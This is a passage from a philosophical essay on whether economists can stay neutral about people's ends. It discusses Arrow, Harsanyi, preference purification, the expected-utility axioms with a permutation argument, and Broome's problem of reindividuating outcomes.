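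Mongin explains that an economist can report that plan B is Pareto-superior to plan A without approving of either, because the definition refers only to people's preferences. To say that B is better for the community, she has to add the value judgment that giving people what they prefer is good. Paul Samuelson and other welfare economists of the 1930s and 1940s made this judgment openly. Some of Robbins's followers in London tried to avoid it by defining Pareto superiority in terms of what people would choose. Mongin replies that this makes the theory uninteresting, because people care about such results only if they think efficiency, freedom or welfare matters.

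Li (2019), in *Morality and value neutrality in economics*, gives a different reason for taking ends as given, which is that economists have no expertise in comparing ultimate standards of value. That is a good reason for economists not to judge what people want, but it does not make one plan better than another. Whether people's wants should decide policy is also a question about ultimate standards, so by Li's argument economists have no special competence to answer it.

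Arrow says that his conditions on a procedure "are of course value judgments". One of them rules out any procedure that, for some pair of policies, would never let the community rank the first above the second, even if every member did. He contrasts this with the Platonic view that there is a social good independent of what anyone desires, which he says the modern temperament finds meaningless. He notes that rulers used the Platonic view to justify government by an elite, though it need not lead there. His condition does not depend on the view being meaningless, since someone who believed in an objective good could support the condition because she distrusted elites.

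Arrow derives the principle that a unanimous preference should prevail from his other conditions. By the condition just described, there must be some pair of rankings for which the community prefers one policy, X, to another, Y. If X then moves to the top of both people's rankings, the community must still prefer it, because Arrow requires that a policy never lose ground when people think better of it. He also requires that the choice between two policies depend only on how people rank those two. So the community must prefer X to Y whenever both people do, however they rank the other policies.

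Deferring to both people still doesn't produce a complete ranking. Arrow proves that if neither may dictate to the other, the community must be indifferent between any two policies that the two people rank in opposite orders. Suppose one person ranks three policies X, Y, Z and the other ranks them Z, X, Y. Both prefer X to Y, so X is better than Y. They disagree about X and Z, and about Y and Z, so each of those pairs must be equally good. But if X and Y are each as good as Z, they are as good as each other, which contradicts X being better. No procedure meets all of Arrow's conditions, so an economist who wants a complete ranking has to give up one of them or bring in something else, such as a comparison of how much each person gains.

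A welfare economist also has to decide which preferences to count. A householder may hate both the factory smoke that ruins his garden and the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Arrow points out that the two dislikes look the same in a formal ranking, and that excluding the second because it is none of the householder's business is another value judgment.

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, use the case of Mr A, who does not want to read a book but wants even more for Ms B not to read it. Suppose Ms B would like to read it, but would like even more for Mr A to read it. If each has a right to decide about his or her own reading, it is better that nobody reads the book than that Mr A does, and better that Ms B reads it than that nobody does. Yet both would rather Mr A read it than Ms B. An economist therefore cannot both respect their rights and follow their unanimous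 preference. If she defers to people because their lives are theirs to direct, she should side with the rights and discount what each wants the other to read. She can do so without thinking these wishes foolish or mistaken, because she objects only that they concern somebody else's life.

### Harsanyi's exclusions

In a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi makes deference a principle of ethics, which he calls "preference autonomy". It holds that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good or bad for him. But Harsanyi thinks it absurd that anyone should be as obliged to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He therefore counts towards social welfare not the preferences people show in their behaviour but their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and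 were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

This exclusion seems to require no judgment about people's ends. If the grass client knows what a lifetime of counting involves and still wants it, her preference gets full weight. A client who wants the counting machine because he misread its failure rate is mistaken about means.

The clause about states of mind is harder to reconcile with neutrality about ends. Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, might know exactly how the pain will feel, reason without error and be calm. Harsanyi would then have to count the man's preference for agony on Tuesday, or say that nobody in a state of mind conducive to rational choice could have it. The second answer would judge the end and attribute the fault to the man's state of mind. The first exclusion is limited to beliefs and mistakes only if the clause means something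 like being sober and unhurried.

Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi's theory becomes inconsistent when he sets aside rash or excited choices, and that it could threaten liberty. The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, because Harsanyi uses the axioms of expected utility to measure preferences, and they don't determine which of a person's preferences to measure. The worry about liberty is better founded, but it depends on what officials may do with their opinion of someone's true preferences. For example, an adviser who thinks her client is too excited to choose well can ask him to wait a day without overriding his choice.

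Harsanyi does assess ends in his other exclusion. He leaves out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argues that the duty to help other people comes from goodwill towards them, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. He says a sadist remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

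Harsanyi excludes sadistic preferences on moral grounds. He allows that a sadist may be well informed and reason carefully, so he is not accusing the sadist of irrationality. A sceptic about ends could therefore accept the exclusion, but an economist who claims never to judge what people want could not. To apply it, she would have to distinguish malice from other motives, such as a wish to see a criminal punished, even though two people with these motives may rank policies identically. Harsanyi admits that a clear criterion is missing. He praises the philosopher Leonard Nelson for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, but complains that Nelson never said how to tell them apart.

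Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that some philosophers resist excluding malicious preferences because what is good for a person differs from what is morally good. On their view, a sadist may be better off when his victim suffers. This is a reason to count his malicious preferences when measuring his welfare, but it does not show that a government should give that welfare any weight.

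### Preferences as evidence

If the hospital client gets his wish, patients in a town he may never visit will recover, and he will have less money. His preference will be satisfied, but he may be no better off. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) therefore deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. They add that false beliefs can lead even people who care only about themselves to prefer what is worse for them. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman also rejects definitions of welfare in terms of preference, though he defends most of the ways economists use preferences.

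Hausman and McPherson propose that economists treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people. This evidence is reliable if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. An economist who accepts this defers to people as sources of information about their own good.

Restricting the evidence to self-interested preferences does not involve assessing people's ends. It excludes the hospital client's preference because that preference carries little information about his own welfare, not because his generosity is a fault. The requirement that people be good judges is different, since only part of it concerns beliefs, such as whether a pension fund is sound. A person could know every relevant fact about a life spent counting grass and still be wrong about whether it would be good for her, because on the evidential view her welfare does not consist in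 getting what she wants.

An economist who treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them has to find out how reliable that evidence is. She needs cases in which she knows what is good for someone without relying on that person's preferences. Sen and Williams mention people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to want freedom. These people may have no false beliefs, so an economist who discounts their contentment must either object to how their wants came about, as Elster would, or hold that freedom is good for people who do not want it. If she holds the latter, she has assessed an end, but she has not yet called anyone irrational, because a person may misjudge her own good without a failure of reason.

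Fumagalli reports that some economists say they use "welfare" as a technical word for a person's preference ranking. This lets them avoid the question, but on that definition, the fact that a policy would raise someone's welfare gives a government no reason to adopt it.

### Correcting choices

Harsanyi assumed that people have true preferences beneath their errors. Behavioural economists have found that many choices depend on how the options are presented, which makes it hard to say what the true preferences are. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug free and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the choosers' median valuation of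 the mug was $3.12 and the sellers' was $7.12.

Many behavioural economists respond with what Hausman calls preference purification. They treat such inconsistencies as mistakes, try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, and judge policies by that. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this method to defend "nudges", which change how options are presented but leave the options themselves in place. They aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

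Sometimes this corrects only the choice of means. Infante and colleagues accept the example of households that buy electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff because the tariffs are complicated. The electricity is the same whoever supplies it, and economists can safely assume that customers would rather pay less. They have no comparable way to identify the mistake about the mug. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to more than double the value you put on it, but an economist can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

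In another experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. It is not obvious that the choice after lunch better shows what they really want, as a planner might claim, because a hungry person imagines hunger more vividly. Appealing to self-control does not settle the question, because choosing chocolate is a lapse only for someone who would, on reflection, rather have an apple. If the planner answers that apples are healthier, she is making her own, possibly correct, judgment about how much health should count against pleasure, rather than correcting a mistake.

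Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a flawless chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists have studied the shell, but they offer no psychology of the agent and take its rationality for granted. The objection is strongest where nothing suggests that a settled preference would remain without the distortions. Sunstein and Thaler themselves say that cafeteria customers whose choices depend on the order of the dishes lack well-formed preferences, so it is hard to see which of the customers' own judgments the cafeteria's director is supposed to serve.

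After Hausman replied to their criticism, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. Fumagalli defends a more modest standard than Thaler and Sunstein's. He relies on informed preferences, which need only accurate information and considered judgment. These preferences may be partly inconsistent, and how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. He rejects as untenable the idea that welfare depends on what people would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

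This standard does not require people to choose flawlessly. Someone still has to decide how much information is enough, and Fumagalli reports the complaint that even "complete information" is inescapably normative. But a norm about information need not be a norm about ends. A doctor can insist that a patient hear the risks of an operation without judging the patient's goals. The mug is a harder case, because the students already knew what a mug was, and it is unclear what further information would bring the two prices together.

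Sugden would rather stop looking for the true preference. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of normative economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could each agree to for their own benefit. An economist who takes this approach can ask whether people are free to make the trades they want without settling what a mug is really worth to its owner. She no longer claims to measure welfare, and she needs a political argument for why that freedom matters.

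## What the axioms of decision theory leave open

To measure how much people prefer one thing to another, Harsanyi relied on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented in 1944. They considered an agent who ranks lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known chances. They gave a short list of conditions, or axioms, that her ranking must satisfy for her to count as maximising expected utility. Modern textbooks usually give four.

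### The four axioms

In the usual notation, A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that she is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or further lotteries, and the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

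1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her comparisons never run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as the option in the middle.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of the same thing to both options does not change which is better.

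Independence has to hold in both directions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives only the step from left to right. That version would allow preferences that no expected utility function can represent. For example, an agent could prefer A to everything else and be indifferent among everything else, even between C and a 99 per cent chance of A.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent who has A would swap it for B, and B for C, but she prefers A to C enough to pay a dollar to get A back. After three trades she has A again but is a dollar poorer, which is a loss by her own standards.

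The other axioms are more open to dispute. Critics of completeness doubt that a rational person must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many people say, contrary to continuity, that they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

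The French economist Maurice Allais produced the standard objection to independence in 1953. In a version of his example, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They also choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many take the chance of $2,500. In each choice, the two options share a 66 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical. Independence says the shared part should make no difference, so people who choose this way both times violate the axiom. Yet their aims, more money and less risk of ending up with none, are ordinary.

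### From a ranking to numbers

Take a finite set of outcomes O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ. According to the theorem, an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that L gives to the outcomes.

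The proof builds on the method that the adviser used with her two clients, with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any other outcome and some gamble between the best and the worst. The chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble leaves the lottery's place in the ranking unchanged. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best, ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces her own ranking. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote a full proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step.

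Consider a patient for whom A is a day without pain, B a day of toothache and C a day of agony. She is indifferent between the toothache for certain and a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of a painless day and a 20 per cent chance of agony. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then

u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

A dentist who knows this can tell her to refuse a treatment that works 70 per cent of the time and accept one that works 90 per cent of the time, if agony is the alternative in both cases.

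The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary. If we gave the painless day 50 and the agony 10, the toothache would get 42, and the advice would be the same. Any two utility functions that represent the same ranking are related by u′ = au + b, where a is positive, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. Mathematicians therefore call utility unique up to positive affine transformation. It makes no sense to say that the toothache is 80 per cent as good as the painless day, because on the second utility scale the figure would be 84 per cent.

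Daniel Bernoulli had proposed the same formula in the eighteenth century, but he interpreted it differently. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that Bernoulli used what money is worth to a person to evaluate gambles, while von Neumann and Morgenstern started with the person's ranking of gambles and derived utilities from it. A bold patient who barely minds toothache and a cautious one who minds it a good deal could both answer 80 per cent, and the theorem would assign them the same utilities.

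### Swapping the outcomes

The patient's preferences are what most people would expect, but the axioms would be just as well satisfied if she preferred agony. To prove this, take any ranking that satisfies them and rearrange the outcomes. Let π be a rule that assigns to each outcome an outcome from the same set, never the same one twice. If L is a lottery, let π(L) be the lottery that results from replacing each prize O with π(O) and leaving the chances alone. Define a new ranking ≽′ as follows:

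L ≽′ M if and only if π(L) ≽ π(M).

The new ranking is complete, because the old one compares π(L) with π(M) whatever L and M are. It is transitive because the old one is. The other two axioms concern mixtures, and here it helps that swapping prizes and then mixing gives the same result as mixing and then swapping:

π(pL + (1 − p)M) = pπ(L) + (1 − p)π(M).

So suppose L ≽′ M ≽′ N. Some probability makes a gamble between π(L) and π(N) exactly as good as π(M) in the old ranking, and the same probability makes a gamble between L and N exactly as good as M in the new one. The new ranking therefore satisfies continuity, and the same substitution shows that it satisfies independence. The new utility function is u′(O) = u(π(O)).

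If π swaps the painless day with the agony and leaves the toothache where it was, the resulting patient likes agony best. She is indifferent between a certain toothache and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of agony and a 20 per cent chance of a painless day, and she satisfies all four axioms. Three outcomes can be ordered without ties in six ways, and ten outcomes in 3,628,800. For each order, some ranking of lotteries consistent with it satisfies the axioms.

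The argument proves that the axioms do not depend on what the outcomes are. If any of them required a preference for painless days as such, some rearrangement would violate it. So nobody can derive from these four axioms alone that one outcome is better than another. Someone who thinks the agony-loving patient must be incoherent therefore has to find a further requirement that she breaks, or show that the outcomes were described wrongly.

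The argument does not prove the exhaustiveness premise, that coherence is all reason demands of preferences. We could add a fifth axiom that forbids preferring a day of agony to a painless day when nothing else differs. The original patient satisfies all five axioms, so the new one is consistent with the others, and the swapped patient shows that the other four do not imply it. Similarly, geometers found models of Euclid's other axioms in which his parallel axiom fails. This proved that the parallel axiom does not follow from the rest, but it did not prove the axiom false.

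The axioms treat all contents alike, but they rule out some ways of valuing things. Consider a woman who would not accept even the smallest risk of killing an innocent person in exchange for a fortune. Her first preference is to gain the fortune with nobody killed, her second is to have no fortune with nobody killed, and her last is to kill someone. The continuity axiom requires some gamble between the first and the last to be exactly as good as the second, but she rejects every such gamble. A collector who would not accept any risk to his stamps violates the axiom in the same way. The axioms therefore exclude absolute priorities, which some moral philosophers defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a prohibition on any risk of killing is hard to live by, because very many acts carry some small risk of it.

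### Choices or states of mind

The theorem applies whether the patient's preferences are facts about what she chooses or facts about what is in her mind. Many economists take them to be facts about choice, so that preferring A to B is roughly choosing A over B, or being disposed to. Samuelson introduced this approach, known as revealed preference, in 1938. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, he wanted a scientific theory of demand that would withstand the criticism that utility is subjective and unobservable. Ken Binmore, who defends the approach in *Rational Decisions* (2009), warns against saying that someone chooses an option because its utility is higher, since the option is assigned a higher utility because she chooses it.

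Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them: that only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent, and that economists should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

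If preferences are only patterns of choice, the grass client's end does not appear in the theory. One woman may count grass from habit and another after long thought about how to live, but if they would choose alike in every situation, they have the same preferences. Economists who read the theory this way therefore cannot use it to show that ends are beyond criticism. An Econlib post (2006) that criticises Gul and Pesendorfer grants them one sensible point, that results in one field cannot contradict results in an unrelated one. Gul and Pesendorfer used this point to defend economics against psychologists, but it also means that a theory only about choices cannot contradict a philosopher who calls the grass client's end irrational.

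Okasha (2015) observes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real. Dietrich and List defend this view for economics too, and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. They argue that even if choices were economists' only evidence, economic theories could still be about more than choices, just as archaeology is about how people lived and not only about the pots archaeologists dig up.

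On some mental readings, a preference is a comparison of desires, so decision theorists describe how desires should fit together and leave open whether any of them is worth having. On others, a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, in which case the grass client makes a claim that could be false when she prefers counting lawns to every other use of her life. Broome argues that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so it binds anyone whose preferences are such judgments.

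If preferences are judgments about what is better, a sceptic about ends cannot rely on Hume's point that passions do not represent the world, because judgments represent something. He could still argue that there are no facts about what is better, or that nobody can have evidence about them. But he would then be arguing about goodness, and the axioms do not support either claim. On this reading, decision theorists' silence about ends would be much like a logician's silence about whether premises are true.

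Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists but does not deny that people have desires. When people explain someone's behaviour, they mention fairly general attitudes, such as a desire to drink some coffee. The preferences in a formal model concern much more specific things, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one is not running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma doubts that such specific attitudes lie behind many of people's choices, including deliberate and sensible ones. She would therefore treat preferences as a summary of choices and infer a person's more general desires from the pattern. She adds that this makes the theory more widely applicable, since researchers have used it to study rats and pigeons as well as people.

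*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that economists cannot leave out the mind completely. They have to describe a person's options as she understands them, because someone who picks the wrong bottle by mistake has not shown that she likes what is in it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) argues that recent defences of this kind fail. If Thoma is right, however, ends are not among the theory's own terms, and an observer infers them from a person's ranking. An adviser would have to make that inference before she could criticise the grass client's end, and the axioms would not help her decide what to say about it.

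### What Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey wanted from the theory

Economists use the same axioms both to predict what people do and to advise them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* contrasts this with chemistry, because chemists do not advise molecules. The two uses allow different responses when someone breaks an axiom. If many people choose as Allais described, an economist who took independence as a prediction has to revise her theory, but an adviser can tell the same people that they have made a mistake.

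The choice-based reading of preference leaves some room for advice. If preferring is choosing, nobody can fail to choose what she prefers, but she can still choose inconsistently over several occasions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which discusses a book by José Luis Bermúdez, accepts that an agent could use the choice-based theory to guide her own actions to some extent. According to Dietrich and List, Okasha goes further and thinks the choice-based reading suits advice, while the mental reading suits explanation.

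Theorists with quite different aims have been drawn to representation theorems, which derive utilities and sometimes probabilities from preferences. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls these theorems the most compelling arguments for maximising subjective expected utility, and credits the most influential ones to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage, Richard Jeffrey, and von Neumann and Morgenstern. The principle specifies how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey did not need the further claim that her desires are beyond criticism.

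In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Ramsey worked out how to measure a person's degrees of belief from what she would bet on. For this he needed some account of what she wants. He limited the essay's subject by using "good" and "bad" to mean only what a person desires or is averse to, and nothing ethical. He also thought one could ask more of beliefs than consistency. After arguing that consistent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, he asked which habits of forming beliefs lead people to the truth. He did not ask a similar question about desires, so the essay gives no reason to think that such a question has no answer.

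Savage, an American statistician, developed the theory for cases in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an agent ranks acts, and an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as getting wet if it rains. If her ranking satisfies his six axioms, it determines a unique probability for each set of states and a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before. She then ranks acts by

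U(f) = u(f(s₁))P(s₁) + u(f(s₂))P(s₂) + …,

where f(s₁) is what act f yields in state s₁. The permutation argument works here as well. After a swap of outcomes, the new ranking satisfies all six axioms with the same probabilities.

Savage recognised that people could read his axioms as predictions, but he mainly wanted to use them to police his own decisions for consistency. He did this with Allais's example. He admitted that he had been drawn to the preferences Allais described, but when he laid the gambles out ticket by ticket, he reversed one of those preferences and said that he had corrected an error. He did not ask whether he was right to want money, and checking whether his decisions were consistent did not require him to.

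Some of Savage's axioms would seem out of place in a list of everything that reason demands. One requires that the agent not be indifferent between all acts. A person who cared about nothing would violate it, but theorists include it because they cannot infer such a person's beliefs from her choices. Another, which Savage needed for his proof, requires that states can be divided into less and less probable parts, as one can do by adding more coin tosses. Someone who treats the axioms as the full content of rationality would therefore have to explain why some of them belong on the list, as well as why nothing is missing from it.

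Jeffrey, an American philosopher, had an aim of another kind. *What Are Preferences*, a set of lecture notes, quotes his statement that *The Logic of Decision* has a philosophical end, the "elucidation of the notions of subjective probability and subjective desirability or utility". He applied both notions to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

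Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂)P(p₂ | p) + …

If the hospital client considers "the hospital opens next year", he averages over the ways it could open, such as with enough nurses or with too few. The same formula applies to each of those cases, because a hospital with enough nurses can also be good or bad in many ways. Savage's outcomes are at least what an agent ultimately cares about, but Jeffrey does not distinguish what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means. Because his theory does not identify ends, it is even further than Savage's from assessing them. Jeffrey was nevertheless interested in people who wish they wanted something else, and in a 1974 paper he examined whether his theory could accommodate preferences about one's own preferences.

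He was also open about why he included the impartiality axiom. "The axiom is there because we need it", he wrote, and he defended it by the plausibility of the result he hoped to derive from it. This is a reasonable way to clarify what "desirability" means, but it would be a poor way to establish where the demands of reason stop.

### What applied models add

The axioms do not require people to look after their own interests or always want more money, as the economists' stock character does. Thaler (2016) lists among the assumptions behind *Homo economicus* that people are motivated primarily by self-interest, even if they sometimes act altruistically towards family and friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the common misconception that a utility function has no room for ethics to the prevalence of selfish preferences in economic models. The hospital client would give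 up his own money so that strangers recover, and his preferences can satisfy the axioms and be represented by a utility function just as a miser's can.

Economists add such content because the axioms alone predict very little about what people will buy. Someone studying insurance might assume that more money is always better and that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The permutation argument provides a test of whether such an assumption goes beyond the axioms. If swapping $10 and $100 turns a ranking that satisfies the assumption into one that violates it, the assumption concerns what people want, not just how their preferences fit together. By this test, "more money is better" goes beyond the axioms, and so does the assumption that people care more about themselves than about strangers.

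The four axioms also leave open how a person weighs rewards at different times. Many models discount later rewards at a constant rate, so that each year's delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. If the factor is 0.95, a hospital that opens in ten years counts for about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) as much as one that opens today. The axioms do not require any discounting, and they allow a person to care more about the distant future than about tomorrow.

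An economist could equally well choose weights that fit Parfit's man, with 0 for pain on any future Tuesday and 1 for pain on any other day. At any given moment, the man's ranking of lotteries would satisfy the four axioms. Economists do not use such weights because hardly anyone cares about pain in that way, or perhaps because they would find it absurd, but the axioms do not rule them out.

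## Whether coherence can be judged without judging ends

To check a person's preferences against the axioms, theorists must first decide which outcomes count as the same. The dentist's calculation treated a day of toothache as one outcome, but if a patient minds toothache more on her birthday, the dentist should have listed two. John Broome argues that deciding which outcomes to list requires a view on what it is reasonable to care about. If he is right, theorists who claim to criticise only incoherence have also been judging ends, at least to some extent.

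### Broome's argument about Maurice

*Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (Broome 1993) addresses people who follow Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational by itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's little finger. Extreme Humeans stop there, but moderate Humeans also think that some combinations of preferences are irrational. They expect preferences about means to fit preferences about results, and a person's preferences to be consistent in the ways decision theorists describe. A moderate Humean is therefore a sceptic about ends who also accepts something very close to the exhaustiveness premise.

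Broome's example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice denies this. Staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, he says, and staying at home after turning down Rome is not, so these are different outcomes. His ranking is then:

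home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Maurice's preferences do not form a circle, and his reasons are easy to understand. Broome argues, roughly, that a problem arises if everyone may use the same defence.

1. Reason requires transitive preferences.
2. Whether someone's preferences are transitive depends on which outcomes count as different.
3. If every difference between outcomes may count, no pattern of choices between pairs of options violates transitivity.
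4. If some differences may not count, reason requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in those ways.
5. A requirement of indifference forbids a particular preference, whatever else the person prefers.
6. Moderate Humeans deny that reason ever forbids a preference in this way.
7. So they must either accept that reason permits any pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

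We can see why the third premise is true by describing each outcome partly by what the person turned down to get it. Three holidays then give six outcomes. Maurice ranks "home instead of Rome" above "Rome instead of home", "Rome instead of mountaineering" above "mountaineering instead of Rome", and "mountaineering instead of home" above "home instead of mountaineering". Transitivity applies only when one outcome appears in two comparisons, as B does in A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Each of these six outcomes appears in only one, so transitivity does not rule out his preferences. The same is true however many options there are and whatever the person chooses.

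Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes a foolish investor, Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If he may treat "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences are as orderly as Maurice's.

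Transitivity still constrains preferences that nobody can act on. Maurice prefers staying home after turning down Rome to visiting Rome, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer staying home after turning down Rome to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying home means turning down mountaineering. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face the corresponding choice, and he doubts that a Humean can explain how anyone would discover a nonpractical preference. People tend to work out what they would prefer in an impossible case by asking which alternative is better, but a Humean does not think that preferences have to fit facts about what is better. Broome concludes that reason leaves a moderate Humean's practical preferences unconstrained, and that she "must either become extreme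 or cease to be a Humean".

Broome treats two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier, and he thinks it must affect how good the outcome is. Maurice has a justifier if turning down the mountains really is cowardly. Herb has none, because a Fiat share pays the same whatever else he could have bought. A theorist could instead list Herb's two Fiat outcomes separately and require him to be indifferent between them. Broome regards the two rules as equivalent, because under either one Herb has no grounds for ranking one Fiat outcome above the other.

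An adviser who faults Herb must hold that it is not worth caring whether Volkswagen was on offer. Although she does not have to compare hospitals with lawns, which plainly differ in ways that could justify a preference, she is making the same kind of judgment as the critics of Parfit's man. He ranks two equal pains differently because one falls on a Tuesday, and they reply that the day of the week gives him no reason to. If reason requires indifference in either case, it rules out something a person might want for its own sake, and scepticism about ends is false.

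Broome's rule is hard to apply, as Filipović shows by changing Maurice's story. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this is a justifier, a theorist has to ask whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse. If any unpleasant feeling makes an option worse, then Herb has a justifier too, provided he feels bad enough about Fiat. Broome therefore needs a fuller account of what is worth caring about than his examples provide. Moderate Humeans cannot appeal to one, because they think no such account exists.

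### Letting the agent draw the distinctions

A Humean might instead let people's own preferences determine which differences count, as James Dreier proposed in 1996. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about having turned down the mountains. If he does, he has two ways of staying at home to rank. If he never noticed the circle, or noticed it and did not care, his preferences are irrational. The test uses preferences that Maurice cannot act on. He can imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive even after he has distinguished the two ways of staying at home.

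Dreier's proposal preserves neutrality, because only Maurice decides whether cowardice matters, and it also makes it possible for preferences to violate transitivity. But the violation no longer shows in what people choose. Two people could make the same choices throughout their lives, yet one would be rational and the other not, because of how they feel about cases that never arise. Economists who define preferences as choices cannot use the test, and an adviser who uses it has to trust what her client tells her.

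Mamou objects that the test gives wrong answers. His Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. Yet she prefers home to Rome, because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. She may well not prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her preferences make sense. But the problem seems to lie in the question used for the test rather than in Dreier's idea. Mauricette distinguishes two versions of Rome, not two versions of home, so an adviser should ask whether she prefers Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou sees that Dreier could extend the test this way, but complains that people would then have to check a great many imaginary choices before they could call themselves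 rational.

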